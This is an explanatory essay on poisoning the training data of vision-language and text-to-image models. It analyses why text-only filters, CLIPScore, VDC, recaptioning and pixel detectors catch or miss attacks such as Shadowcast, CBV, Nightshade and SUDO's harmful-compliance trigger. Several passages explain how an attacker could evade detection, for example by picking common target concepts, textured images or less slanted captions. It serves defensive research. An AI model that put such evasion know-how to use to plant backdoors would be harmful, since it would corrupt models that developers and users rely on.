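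Little of that difference came from detecting an attack. Film reviews with a rare trigger word survived the individual filters 3.4 percentage points less often than the originals, entirely because of the perplexity filter. The pipelines have no perplexity filter, and the reviews with the trigger survived them as often as the originals. For SUDO, an attack that teaches a chat model to obey harmful requests when it sees a trigger, the poisoned texts survived one pipeline 6.4 points more often than the clean ones. SUDO replaces brief refusals with fluent answers, and some of the cleaning rules favour longer texts. The developers of these pipelines wanted to select well-formed writing, not to stop attackers, and none of the three attacks involves images. The result is evidence about ordinary data cleaning, but it does not test a filter built to find poisons.

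Filters built or adapted to detect poisons have also done badly on fluent text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of a language-model judge and three anomaly detectors on poisons that resemble ordinary questions and answers. Most configurations found none of them, and the best missed more than half.

Draganov and colleagues gave their auditor even more help by telling it the target and exactly how the attack worked. To make the poisons, they told one model to love a target such as the United Kingdom and to answer everyday questions concisely, then removed every answer that visibly referred to the target. When asked to explain what an API is, for example, the model answered "A software intermediary". Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target. The auditor, GPT-5.1-mini, then filtered the data again and found faint traces,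 such as a party checklist that said "bin liners" where an American would write "trash bags". But neither this filter nor rewriting every answer with another model consistently stopped the attack, although a language-model judge did stop several older attacks.

In the main experiments, however, every example in the dataset was poisoned, and the attack weakened as the proportion of poisoned examples fell. The attack is therefore a hard test of what an auditor can find in text, but a less realistic model of an attacker who controls 1% of a dataset.

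## Why the text score is the same for a poison and its clean twin

Draganov and colleagues' attack worked through the words of the answers, and their auditor, which searched those words, found only faint traces of it. When an attacker alters only pixels, the poison has exactly the same text as its clean twin, the untouched photograph with the same caption, so a filter that receives only text has no basis for treating the two differently.

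### The argument for a single example

Write a training example as $(x, t)$, where $x$ is the image and $t$ is all of its text, the instruction as well as the response. A text-side filter computes a score $s(t)$ and removes the example if the score is too high. If the attacker changes the pixels by $\delta$, then

$$\text{score}(x + \delta,\ t) = s(t) = \text{score}(x,\ t) \quad \text{for every } \delta$$

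The two scores are equal because $s$ does not depend on the image. The score would stay the same even if an attacker swapped in a photograph of something else, which is why a text filter can also pass a dirty-label poison with a plausible caption.

A more capable language model gives the developer a better $s$, but $s$ is still a function of the same text. Xu and colleagues print a poisoned caption that describes "a low fuel light, represented by a gas pump icon". An auditor with expert knowledge of dashboards could confirm that low-fuel lights do use this icon, but it would be equally right about the poison and the twin. Combining several filters doesn't help either, because a rule that takes a perplexity score, a toxicity score and an auditor's rating is also a function of $t$. So is a classifier trained on the captions of earlier attacks.

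When the auditor is a language model, it usually samples its words, so its answers can vary between runs. It might flag the poison on one run and pass its clean twin on the next. But the probability of a flag is the same for both, so averaging over many runs gives both the same rating.

The argument applies to a filter if and only if its input cannot change when the pixels change. A VLM's description of the image can change, as can any text that software extracts from the image, and a checksum of the image file almost certainly will. A language model that receives any of these is not a text-side filter in the sense used here, even though its input is all text.

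A text-side filter can still remove a poison. If the caption contains a rare surname, a perplexity filter may remove both the poison and its twin. The developer cares whether the filter removes poisons more often than it removes clean examples in general, and that depends on how the captions of the two groups differ.

### How far recall can exceed the false positive rate

Let $P(t)$ be the probability that a poisoned example has the text $t$, and $Q(t)$ the same probability for a clean example. Let $r(t)$ be the probability that the filter removes an example with that text. The filter's recall is the sum of $P(t)\,r(t)$ over all texts, and its false positive rate is the sum of $Q(t)\,r(t)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

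$$\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate} = \sum_t \big(P(t) - Q(t)\big)\, r(t) \;\le \sum_{t:\,P(t) > Q(t)} \big(P(t) - Q(t)\big)$$

Since $r(t)$ lies between 0 and 1, the difference is largest when the filter removes every text that is more common among poisons than among clean examples and keeps every other text. The sum on the right is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when poisoned and clean examples have the same distribution of texts and 1 when they share no texts.

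Suppose, with invented figures, that captions come in only three kinds.

| Kind of caption | Share of clean captions | Share of poisoned captions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 70% | 40% |
| Description that names a product | 20% | 30% |
| Description that praises a product | 10% | 30% |

The last two kinds are more common among the poisons, by 10 and 20 percentage points, so the total variation distance is 0.30. This means that the recall of a filter that reads only the captions can't exceed its false positive rate by more than 30 points. A filter that removes both kinds reaches this limit, with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 30%. One that removes only the praise has a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%, a gap of 20 points.

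The bound can be loose at low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 5%, it limits recall to 35%, but recall here cannot exceed 15% because no kind of caption is more than three times as common among the poisons as among the clean examples.

For the hypothetical filter in the first section, which caught 90% of the poisons at a false positive rate of 5%, the distance would have to be at least 0.85. A text-side filter could perform that well only if the poisons' captions were very different from the captions in the rest of the data.

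### Fifty poisons among 3,500 clean pairs

An attacker who gains access to 3,550 image–text pairs could pick 50 at random, alter their images and leave every annotation unchanged. Those 50 pairs would be unchanged-text poisons. The numbers match one of the settings in Xu and colleagues' Shadowcast, though that attack adds new captions.

Every pair was equally likely to be picked for poisoning. If 6% of the captions mention a dog, then on average 6% of the poisoned captions do too, and the same is true of any other property of the text, including high perplexity or a suspicious rating from an auditor. So $P$ and $Q$ are the same distribution, the total variation distance between them is zero, and the average recall equals the false positive rate.

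This result applies to any text filter that the developer chooses without knowing which pairs the attacker picked. A developer who did know could use a list of the 50 poisoned captions as the filter. If no two captions in the dataset were alike, that filter would have 100% recall and no false positives.

The table shows what happens as the developer lowers the cut-off.

| Clean pairs removed | Poisons removed, on average | Clean pairs left | Poisons left | Poison rate afterwards |
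|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,500 | 50 | 1.4% |
| 175 (5%) | 2.5 | 3,325 | 47.5 | 1.4% |
| 1,750 (50%) | 25 | 1,750 | 25 | 1.4% |
| 2,800 (80%) | 40 | 700 | 10 | 1.4% |

The filter does no better than deleting pairs at random, though luck can make it look better or worse on a particular dataset. At the 5% setting, it would miss all 50 poisons about 8% of the time and catch six or more about 4% of the time. A developer who tested it on only one poisoned dataset and caught six could easily mistake luck for a weak ability to detect the attack.

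Removing 80% of the data would leave only ten poisons, which might still weaken the attack, depending on whether the number of poisons or their share of the data matters more. Either way, the developer would benefit just as much from removing the same number of pairs at random.

### When the attacker picks the subject

A real attacker has a reason not to pick pictures at random. In the main version of CBV, Guo and colleagues want the model to write "dog" when shown people and a trigger. An attacker with that aim might well alter only pictures whose captions already mention a dog. Each caption would be unchanged, but the poisoned captions as a group would no longer resemble the rest of the corpus.

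Suppose that 200 of the 3,550 captions mention a dog and that the attacker alters 50 of those pictures. A filter that rejects every caption mentioning a dog removes all 50 poisons but only 150 of the 3,500 clean pairs, a false positive rate of 4.3%. The total variation distance has risen from zero to about 0.96, although the attacker has not changed any text.

That filter is much less useful than you would expect from its figures, because it works only if the developer already suspects dogs. If the corpus consisted of about 18 subjects of this size, a developer who guessed which one to remove would be right about one time in 18, so recall and false positive rate would both average about 6%, no better than chance.

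Even a developer who guessed right would have to discard every dog picture to remove all the poisons. The attacker may again have chosen at random among the 200 dog captions, in which case a text filter cannot separate the 50 poisons from the 150 clean pairs. Removing half of the poisons would then mean discarding about half of the clean dog pictures too.

### Sixty captions about one warning light

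A text-based method has more to detect in Shadowcast, because the attacker adds new captions. For one task, Xu and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to mention "low fuel light" in every caption, and both captions they print contain that exact phrase.

Suppose 10 of the 3,500 clean captions name the low-fuel light. After the attacker adds 50 poisons, 60 of the 3,550 captions name it, so the phrase's share rises almost sixfold, from 0.29% to 1.69%. A developer who noticed the jump and removed all 60 pairs would catch every poison and lose only 10 clean pairs, a false positive rate of 0.29%.

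A filter that scores captions one at a time cannot use this evidence, because a caption about a low-fuel light is equally ordinary whether it is the tenth or the sixtieth. The developer needs a count over the whole corpus and a baseline to compare it with, such as last month's version of the dataset. Without that baseline, a phrase that appears in 1.69% of captions would not look unusual. Li and colleagues point out that natural captions also repeat common objects and templates, so they treat a high count as more informative when the same examples also show unusual relations between image and text.

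Comparing the count with a baseline does not distinguish poisoning from a legitimate increase in photographs of a subject. A garage might contribute 50 genuine photographs of low-fuel lights for a repair guide, or an election might bring in 50 new photographs of a candidate. The count would rise from 10 to 60, just as it would in an attack, and filtering out all 60 captions would remove 60 clean pairs and no poisons.

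No refinement of the count can separate the two cases if it uses only text. Replacing each altered image in the poisoned corpus with the original produces a clean corpus with the same captions, in which the burst is 50 correctly captioned photographs. Any statistic computed from the captions alone, $T(t_1, \dots, t_N)$, therefore has the same value for both corpora, so the argument about one poison and its twin also applies to whole datasets.

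Li and colleagues argue that effective poisons must reinforce one another during training, but they allow for a shared pattern in the image as well as in the text. A successful attack may therefore leave no pattern for a text statistic to pick up.

The count still narrows the search from 3,550 pairs to 60. A developer could run image checks on those 60 that would be impractical on the full set, or ask who contributed them. In a large dataset, the developer might even be able to discard every burst. If a corpus of 158,000 pairs had 40 honest bursts of 50 pairs each, discarding them all would remove 2,000 pairs, or about 1.3%. Those pairs would all cover subjects that had recently become more common, which may be the subjects the developer collected new data to cover.

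An attacker can also make the jump smaller by choosing a destination concept that is already common. In the two-feature model from earlier, correct pictures of the destination concept don't counteract the poison the way correct pictures of the original concept do. An attacker could therefore have a rare object misread as something already named in 500 captions. Adding 50 poisons would raise that count by only 10%, and removing all 550 captions would discard 14% of the clean data.

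### Captions that argue a case

Captions in the naming attacks need little more than a name, while those in the persuasion attacks also need supporting claims, such as the health claims in the junk-food task. For the video-game task, the captions had to describe the activity as good for children's physical health and, where appropriate, the children as focused and having a great time.

The captions read more like advertising than description. One calls a platter of fruit and almonds "a feast of healthy food". Another, for a photograph of children playing football, adds "It's an excellent activity for their physical health." If the instruction only asked for a description of the picture, an auditor could reasonably object that the response had drifted into health advice.

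An auditor might also catch a factual error. One caption describes avocados, tomatoes and zucchini as "great sources of fiber, vitamins and essential amino acids". The claims about fiber and vitamins are reasonable, but the one about amino acids is doubtful because these foods contain little protein. The poison is still clean-label because the error is not about what the picture shows. GPT-3.5-turbo generated the nutritional claims from general knowledge and could have got any of them wrong.

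Suppose an auditor flagged 35 of the 50 persuasion captions and 105 of the 3,500 clean ones. The recall would be 70% and the false positive rate 3%. By the bound, this 67-point gap would mean that the total variation distance was at least 0.67, so the attacker's captions would be far from a random sample of the corpus. The auditor would still miss 15 poisons. The naming attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time with 30, but it is hard to say whether 15 would be enough for a persuasion attack.

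This would be a success for a text-side filter, and the invariance argument does not rule it out. But the auditor would be reacting to slanted writing, so it would flag an untouched photograph of a salad with the same caption just as often. The false positive rate could be much higher in a nutrition dataset, where honest captions often discuss vitamins and protein.

The attacker can reduce the slant by having the instruction ask why the meal is healthy, which makes the same caption a fitting answer. The attacker could also tone the captions down, but that could weaken the poison, which is why Xu and colleagues had the first drafts rewritten. So a persuasion attack may face a trade-off between strength and concealment that a naming attack largely avoids.

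An auditor may also flag a naming poison by accident. One of the printed captions for the Trump-to-Biden task describes Biden in military uniform with a sword and says he looks like Napoleon, which seems absurd without the picture. Xu and colleagues collected their photographs through an image search and based the first draft of each caption on the picture, so the search probably returned a doctored or joke image that the caption describes correctly. An auditor that removed the example because of its caption would be right to remove it, but its reason would have nothing to do with the poisoning.

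### What researchers have measured

Nobody seems to have published a test of a perplexity filter, a toxicity classifier or a language-model auditor on the captions of Shadowcast or CBV. Xu and colleagues tested no filters. Guo and colleagues tested four defences against CBV, all of which work with a trained model instead of filtering its training text. Li and colleagues compared their own filter with three others on both attacks, and all three use the images. The claim that ordinary text filters miss these poisons therefore rests on the argument above rather than on measurement.

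A poison that leaves the text unchanged must get the same text score as its clean twin, so there is no need to measure the difference. Shadowcast's captions are new and might differ from the rest of the data in ways that a filter can use, so testing a filter on them could be informative.

Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They measured two text-only statistics that compare each caption with the rest of the corpus. Text density depends on how close a caption's features are to those of its nearest neighbours. Text-Span Frequency measures how common a caption's most common short phrase is across the corpus. They set the cut-off for each statistic to flag 5% of the clean examples, so flagging at random at the same rate would catch about 5% of the poisons.

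Text density detected none of the Shadowcast poisons, and Text-Span Frequency detected 2%. Neither detected any poisons from MP-Nav, a related attack with more carefully chosen concepts and examples. Text-Span Frequency did much better on some attacks that repeat a target phrase, but both statistics did worse than chance on Shadowcast and MP-Nav.

A result below chance means that the captions do differ from the clean ones, but in the opposite direction from the one the test was designed to detect. The median Text-Span Frequency of the Shadowcast poisons was 1.77 interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of the clean values) below the clean median. The lower quartile of the clean values cannot be more than one interquartile range below their median, so at least half of the poisons must lie below that quartile. A filter that removed everything below it would have caught at least half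 of the poisons while removing no more than a quarter of the clean examples. The total variation distance for these captions was therefore at least 0.25, compared with zero for randomly chosen poisons with unchanged text.

The shift probably runs in this direction, even though the attack repeats one phrase in every caption, because Text-Span Frequency keeps only the most common phrase in each caption. If many clean captions share a stock opening, they get high values. GPT-3.5-turbo varied its openings, with phrases such as "The depiction illustrates" and "The picture showcases", and a phrase that occurs only in the poisons can't be more common than the poisons themselves. If so, the statistic is measuring differences in writing style, which an attacker could remove by imitating the target dataset. These figures don't show how well a different test would work, such as comparing the count of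 "low fuel light" with an earlier baseline.

Testing the three ordinary filters directly would take little compute, because it needs no VLM training. Xu and colleagues made 200 to 300 poisons for each of their four tasks, and the clean set has only 3,500 captions. A researcher could run all of these captions through each filter and compare recall at a fixed false positive rate. Also scoring the first drafts of the poisoned captions, written before GPT-3.5-turbo revised them, would separate the effect of the rewriting from that of the subject matter. A text filter seems most likely to beat chance on the persuasion tasks.

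## Checking whether the text fits the image

An agreement check tests whether the text accurately describes the image, so unlike a text filter, it can at least respond to the attacker's changes to the pixels. Many developers already run such checks for quality control. LAION-400M, a public dataset of web images and captions, excludes pairs that CLIP scored as badly matched.

### How the checks work

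CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce vectors of the same length. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $e_x$ for the image and $e_t$ for the text:

$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x, t) = \frac{e_x \cdot e_t}{\|e_x\|\,\|e_t\|}$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, but in practice good matches score far below 1. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.314 between a text-to-image model's pictures and their prompts. A developer therefore usually ranks the image-text pairs by score and discards the lowest few per cent.

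CLIPScore is well suited to detecting dirty-label poisons because CLIP was trained to give low scores to captions that don't match their images. ToxicTextCLIP pairs a photograph of a boat with a caption about a hare, which is easy to detect. A small error in a long caption is harder to detect because CLIPScore gives only one score for the whole caption.

The Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC) instead uses a language model to write questions about the image based on the text. A VLM answers them from the image, and VDC compares the answers with the text. For a photograph of Biden captioned "Donald Trump speaks at a lectern in front of two American flags," the questions might be who the speaker is and what stands behind him. The VLM answers "Joe Biden" and "two flags", and the first answer contradicts the caption. Asking about each detail separately can expose a false name that barely changes an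 overall score, though it takes several model calls per example.

In recaptioning, a captioning model writes a new caption for every image. The developer can then remove pairs whose old and new captions disagree, or discard all the old captions and train on the new ones. Training only on the new captions stops an ordinary dirty-label poison without detecting it. If a photograph of a check-engine light has a false caption, the captioner describes it as a check-engine light, and the model never trains on the false caption.

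Replacing the captions might also weaken a persuasion attack, because a captioner would probably leave out the added health claims. It would help less against a naming attack, since most captioners would name a famous politician or a warning light anyway.

A VLM can also measure how surprising a response is given the image. The perplexity formula stays the same, except that each word's probability depends on the image $x$ and the instruction $q$ as well as the earlier words: $p(w_i \mid x, q, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$.

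If a VLM shown an image of Biden gives "Joe" a probability of 0.9 as the first word and "Donald" 0.001, and the later words are equally likely in both captions, the false 12-word caption about Trump has a perplexity 76% higher than the same caption with Biden's name. In a 100-word response, the same change would raise the perplexity by only 7%, which a filter could easily miss.

*BYORn*, a defence published in June 2026, applies the same idea during fine-tuning. It relies on poisoned responses often being implausible to a pretrained model, given the image and the instruction. The method replaces such responses with ones the model generates, so that training no longer links the trigger to the attacker's words. *BYORn* reports better resistance to backdoors with little loss of ordinary performance, even against attackers who designed their poisons to get around it. A poisoned response that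 visibly doesn't fit its image is implausible almost by definition, but one that describes the image accurately may not be.

### What CLIPScore and VDC removed

Li and colleagues ran both filters on all 19 of their attack configurations. The table gives eight of them, with the dirty-label attacks first.

| Attack | Training text | CLIPScore recall | CLIPScore false positives | VDC recall | VDC false positives |
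|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning | Describes something else | 100.0% | 4.8% | 32.0% | 31.0% |
| Patch Backdoor | Describes something else | 97.4% | 4.6% | 98.4% | 31.0% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | Describes something else | 93.7% | 4.1% | 93.8% | 31.1% |
| VL-Trojan | The attacker's response | 96.6% | 4.6% | 86.2% | 16.2% |
| TokenSwap | Misstates how objects relate | 6.3% | 3.9% | 18.9% | 15.8% |
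| CBV | Original annotation | 7.6% | 4.9% | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| Shadowcast | True, newly written | 0.0% | 5.2% | 14.0% | 23.4% |
| MP-Nav | Plausible for the picture | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 23.4% |

CLIPScore removed more than 93% of the poisons in six configurations and less than 27% in each of the other thirteen. It is very good at catching text about a different subject from the image. But TokenSwap's texts misstate the relations between objects, and CLIPScore did little better on them than random deletion.

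Neither filter was useful against Shadowcast or MP-Nav. VDC removed 23.4% of the clean data but only 14% of the Shadowcast poisons, which is worse than chance. This may be because a VLM drafted the Shadowcast captions from the unaltered images, so another VLM could well find fewer faults in them than in the rest of the corpus.

Training on the filtered data gave the result you would expect. Shadowcast's success rate fell by only 0.17 percentage points with either filter.

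In the corresponding MP-Nav result, CLIPScore removed none of the poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell by 12.7 points. The drop must come from the removal of clean examples or from variation between training runs, so a drop of that size in this comparison is weak evidence that a filter works.

VDC also did poorly on Targeted Poisoning, with a recall of 32% at a false positive rate of 31%, which is about what random deletion achieves. This is surprising because the attack is dirty-label, and VDC caught nearly all of Patch Backdoor's poisons in the same corpus. Attacks of this kind often repeat one picture with many false captions, so a VLM that misjudges the picture could miss the whole group, though this explanation is a guess. The result does show that a filter with access to the image can still miss poisons whose text is plainly wrong.

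The share of clean examples that VDC removes depends heavily on the dataset. Its false positive rate was about 10% on MS COCO captions, 31% on CC3M and 66% on CIRR. CC3M's captions come from the alternative text of web images, which often describes a picture loosely. CIRR's texts specify how one picture should differ from another, so a check for whether the text describes the image will flag many of them.

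Filters with similar recall can also lead to very different models. CLIPScore and VDC both removed about 94% of the ToxicTextCLIP poisons. Filtering with CLIPScore lowered the attack's success rate from 93.1% to about 47%, while filtering with VDC left it essentially unchanged. The two filters must have missed different poisons or removed different clean examples, and recall doesn't measure either difference.

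In a second experiment in the same paper, the median Shadowcast poison fits its caption slightly less well than the median clean example, by 0.55 interquartile ranges. But only 2% of the poisons score low enough to fall among the worst-matched 5% of clean pairs. The altered pixels may have lowered the scores, but by far too little for a filter that removes only the worst matches to catch many of the poisons.

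The two experiments agree closely on Shadowcast, but not on an attack named BadCLIP. CLIP scores caught 2% of the BadCLIP poisons in one experiment and 98% in the other, at similar false positive rates. The 98% figure fits the training results better, because CLIPScore filtering cut BadCLIP's success rate by almost 70 percentage points.

### Which encoder does the checking

Whether a check objects to a clean-label poison depends on its encoder. Suppose first that the check uses $F$, the same vision encoder as the VLM under attack. Its score is then a function of the features and the text, $c(F(x), t)$. If the score can change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between features, then

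$$|c(F(x_p), t) - c(F(x_o), t)| \le L\,\|F(x_p) - F(x_o)\|_2$$

The attacker minimized the distance on the right when making the poison $x_p$. The smaller this distance, the closer the poison's score must be to that of a dirty-label example, the check-engine photograph $x_o$ paired with the same low-fuel caption. A check that uses the target's own features must therefore score the poison almost as it would a dirty-label poison, even though a text filter cannot distinguish it from its clean counterpart.

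The two-feature model gives an idea of the sizes. Suppose the low-fuel caption has the vector (0, 1), the same as an untouched low-fuel photograph. The features for the second and third encoders are invented.

| Picture, with the low-fuel caption | Features in the checking encoder | Cosine with the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Poison, seen by an encoder that the attack barely affects | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.99 |
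| Poison, seen by an encoder that the attack half fools | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| Poison, seen by the target encoder | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.11 |
| Untouched check-engine photograph | (1, 0) | 0.00 |

An encoder that the attack barely affects represents the image roughly as a person would see it, so the pair passes. The target encoder represents the image as the original concept, which doesn't match the text, so the pair fails. Both results are inferences from how the attacker builds the poison. Nobody seems to have published a test of Shadowcast that uses the target's own encoder for this check.

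The result may be messier in practice because the collision is never exact. A VLM may also take its features from a different layer than the one CLIP uses to match images with text, so a picture could fool the VLM without fully fooling the check. And the check only works if the encoder separates the two concepts. If the encoder barely distinguishes two dashboard symbols, even the untouched check-engine photograph will score fairly well with the wrong caption.

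The available results fit this account loosely. Li and colleagues computed their image and text features with ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, while LLaVA-1.5, the main victim in the original Shadowcast experiments, uses a larger version. If their CLIPScore filter also used the small version and their victim used the larger one, then the filter passed every poison even though its encoder was fairly similar to the target encoder. The median may have shifted only a little because the attack only slightly fooled the filter's encoder.

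Poisons can also carry over between encoders, as Xu and colleagues found with two other VLMs. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder needs poisons that fool several, and a defender could use any of those encoders to detect them. CBV's poisons should be a good test case because its designers made them with CLIP. CLIPScore removed only 7.6% of them, but CBV barely worked in that reproduction, so it is hard to tell how any encoder represented its poisons.

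Unlike an attacker, who may have to guess, the developer knows which encoder the VLM uses. The developer could check the text against the image twice, once with that encoder and once with an unrelated one. If both checks show a mismatch, the text is probably just wrong. If only the check with the VLM's encoder shows one, the image is worth inspecting, because feature collision would produce that pattern.

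The check would also flag some genuine photographs, because the encoder will misread images such as a low-fuel light at an odd angle. The model can learn from these examples, so discarding them all could hurt its performance.

*BYORn* may already come close to checking the text against the image as the target model processes it, since it uses a pretrained model to judge each response and write the replacement. If the pretrained model classifies the poisoned picture as a check-engine light, it should rate the low-fuel caption as implausible and replace it with one about a check-engine light. In the two-feature model, training on that new pair would lower the low-fuel score of check-engine photographs by 0.45, as much as the original poison would have raised it. *BYORn* presents its results for backdoors in general, so this remains a prediction for Shadowcast.

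By the same reasoning, recaptioning stops this kind of poison only if the captioner misreads the image. An accurate captioner writes another true caption about a low-fuel light, and the poison keeps working. The poison fails if the attack makes the captioner describe a check-engine light instead.

For use after training, *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) instead proposes that an independent VLM audit the predictions of a model that may contain a backdoor. A backdoor can corrupt a model's checks on itself, but it can't carry over to an auditor with separate weights. For screening data before training, a clean copy of the target's encoder avoids that problem and still extracts the features that the attacker targeted.

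### Nightshade's tests of filtering and recaptioning

Researchers first tested these checks against feature collision on image generators. Nightshade, a 2023 attack that Jang and colleagues list among the forerunners of their own, makes a text-to-image model draw a cat when the user asks for a dog. A Nightshade poison looks like a dog and has text about a dog, but its altered pixels give it the features of a cat in the generator's encoder.

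Nightshade's designers scored each image-text pair with an alignment model, which measures how well the text matches the image, and set the cut-off to remove 10% of the clean pairs. This filter caught 89% of simple dirty-label poisons but only 47% of Nightshade's. If a concept had 300 Nightshade poisons, about 159 would remain. Removing the detected poisons lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4%.

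They attributed this to the two encoders having learned different tasks. An alignment model learns to match pictures with text and attends to high-level content, while the generator's encoder learns to reconstruct pictures and may depend more on fine detail. Alterations designed for one therefore had little effect on the other. They suggested that a developer might build an alignment model closer to the one used to make the poisons, but left that for later work.

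Another of their filters came closer to testing this by removing the examples with the highest training loss under a clean, pretrained image generator. They reasoned that a picture with a cat's features and a dog's caption should be hard for the generator to fit. The filter again caught 47% of the poisons at a 10% false positive rate. That is well above chance, so the poisons did tend to raise the loss of a model of the kind under attack. But many ordinary web pairs also had a high loss, and the filter cut the attack's success by less than 5%. Training loss is only a rough measure of disagreement between text and image, so the result supports checking with the target's encoder but doesn't show how well that would work on a VLM.

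Recaptioning failed because it often restored the poison's text. The designers discarded all the text and had BLIP, a captioning model, describe every picture. BLIP often named the dog or something related, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%. They reasoned that most captioners are built on alignment models and so share those models' weakness.

### Changes that the caption never mentions

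In some attacks, the change to the image is visible to anyone who looks in the right place, but the caption doesn't mention it. The caption is still accurate, so there is no error for a check to detect, whichever encoder it uses.

*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tests backdoors in models that both read and generate text and images. Its poisons have small local edits in the picture, and their text differs from the clean version by one common word. For poisons aimed at the concept "anarchy symbol", the CLIP similarity between that phrase and the picture was nearly the same with and without the edit. Even a developer who guessed the attacker's concept and searched for it with CLIP would have had trouble telling the edited pictures from the unedited ones.

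Jang and colleagues inserted company logos into the training pictures of a text-to-image model and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on the same logo often enough starts to add it to unrelated pictures. On a dataset of Midjourney images, the insertion changed the average similarity between picture and caption by 0.008, which is tiny compared with typical scores of about 0.31. An attacker could remove even that risk of detection by choosing pictures that already fit their captions well.

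Jang and colleagues also had people and GPT-4o, a multimodal model OpenAI released in 2024, judge whether pictures were suitable for training. For the human study, they mixed 25 poisoned pictures with 25 originals. GPT-4o rejected the poisoned pictures about as often as the untouched ones, although it easily spotted logos that had simply been pasted on in random places. A newer model might notice more. The task was in one respect harder than checking whether a picture matches its caption, because GPT-4o had to look for any sign of manipulation, and the caption would not have helped.

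GPT-4o did better when asked about several pictures together. It could pick out the repeated logo, and then kept finding it in later pictures. The researchers considered this check too expensive for a large dataset. It also suits an attack that needs a lot of repetition. Without a trigger in the text, poisoning a quarter of the Midjourney dataset put the logo in only 10.5% of the generated pictures, and poisoning all of it raised that to 45%. Shadowcast needs a far smaller share of the data and has no visible object for GPT-4o to find.

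The most recent test of a caption-based check comes from an attack on retrieval, not training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model looks up stored material when a user asks a question and bases its answer on what it finds. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited stored pictures to support a wrong answer. The edits may change an object's colour, a sign's wording or the number of things in the scene.

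Researchers tested a defence by having GPT-5.4 caption 180 edited pictures. One language model then searched each caption for jailbreak instructions, and another checked the caption's claims against the web. Together, the two checks blocked 41 of the 180, or 22.78%. That figure may overstate how much they detected, because the test didn't measure how often the same checks block captions of unedited pictures.

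Most edits went undetected because a caption only summarizes the picture. A VLM asked to describe a picture of a rooster attends to the whole bird. It attends to the feet when someone asks how many toes a rooster has, but by then it is already using the edited picture as evidence. The edit barely changed the caption's numerical representation for 88.3% of the sampled pictures. The same two steps blocked every example of PoisonedEye, an older attack that writes its instructions into the text.

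This weakness should also affect the screening of training data. A recaptioner that misses the toes will write the same caption for both versions of the picture. VDC would have trouble too if it draws its questions from the existing text, because a caption that never mentions the toes provides no basis for a question about them.

Liang and colleagues also ran TruFor, a forensic tool that checks only the picture for signs of editing. It flagged 7 of the 180 pictures (3.89%). The average score was 0.11, below the default threshold of 0.5.

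## Inspecting the image itself

TruFor, which missed most of the edits in Vis-Poison, searches for signs that someone has changed part of a picture. In a Shadowcast poison, the attacker changes pixel values all over the picture by a few levels each, so there is no single edited part to find. A developer can still try three other checks, none of which requires the caption. The first looks for the grain that these changes leave in the pixels. The other two use a vision encoder. One searches for pictures with unusual features, and the other alters each picture slightly to see whether its features change sharply.

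### Traces in the pixels

Suppose part of a picture is flat blue sky, where every pixel has the value 180 in one colour channel. After the attack, the values there may range from 172 to 188. A program can detect this by comparing each pixel with the average of its neighbours. In gravel, neighbouring values may already differ by 50, so a change of 8 is hard to detect this way.

Camera sensors add noise to ordinary pictures taken in dim light, and JPEG compression leaves faint blocks and ripples around edges. A filter strict enough to catch every poison would probably also discard many night-time and heavily compressed photographs.

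An attacker's changes have more structure than sensor noise, which might help a detector. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) studies the patterns that Nightshade adds to images, along with those from Glaze, a related tool that artists use to stop image generators from copying their style. The patterns were regular and closely followed each picture's content. They added energy along the directions of detail that already dominated the picture instead of spreading noise evenly, so a detector that expects uniform noise may miss them. Applying both tools in turn made the traces easier to detect.

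How well these methods work depends on the picture. Martin and colleagues write, in their summary of earlier work on removing such patterns, that heavily textured or noisy art hides the patterns better than flat-shaded art does. An attacker who can choose the pictures could choose textured ones.

CBV may leave no added grain, because a diffusion model redraws part of the picture. A detector of AI-generated images might flag the redrawn picture, but it would also flag the synthetic pictures that some developers include on purpose.

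### LightShed, a detector trained on known tools

A developer who has the tool that made a perturbation can use it to produce any number of examples. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) uses this to build a detector for Nightshade, Glaze and similar tools. According to Fast Company Middle East, the researchers trained the detector on clean and poisoned versions of the same images. Since both versions show the same thing, the detector has to learn what the tool adds.

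Martin and colleagues describe how it works. A neural network learns to discard the content of a picture and output only an estimate of the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. LightShed then computes the Shannon entropy of that estimate,

$$H(\hat\delta) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of its values that equal $k$. A blank estimate has an entropy of 0, while one that is half +8 and half −8 has an entropy of 1 bit. LightShed flags the picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold, presumably because a clean picture should give a nearly blank estimate. It can then subtract the estimate to clean the picture.

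LightShed detected Nightshade images with 99.98% recall and no false positives, compared with 47% recall for the filters that Nightshade's designers tried. A perturbation that is almost invisible to a person can therefore be easy to detect for a program trained on thousands of similar ones.

It is less clear how well LightShed would detect a perturbation from an unfamiliar tool. Foerster and colleagues write that it generalizes across perturbation techniques, so a single model can recognize poisoned images. That could mean one model covers several tools it was trained on, or that it also recognizes new ones. The narrower meaning fits the LightShed project page, where the researchers describe detecting "known poisoning techniques" and learning from publicly available examples. It also fits Foerster's explanation to Fast Company Middle East that the perturbation looks different in each image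 but "it's still the same process that is applied".

Shadowcast uses a different kind of encoder from Nightshade and limits the size of its changes in a different way. A detector trained on Nightshade might therefore miss Shadowcast entirely.

Finding out would take fairly little computing time. Xu and colleagues have released their code, and each poison took them an average of 86 seconds on one graphics card, so making 3,500 would take about 84 hours. A researcher could train a detector on poisons made with one encoder and test it on poisons made with another. A harder test would let the attacker adjust the poisons until the detector no longer flagged them.

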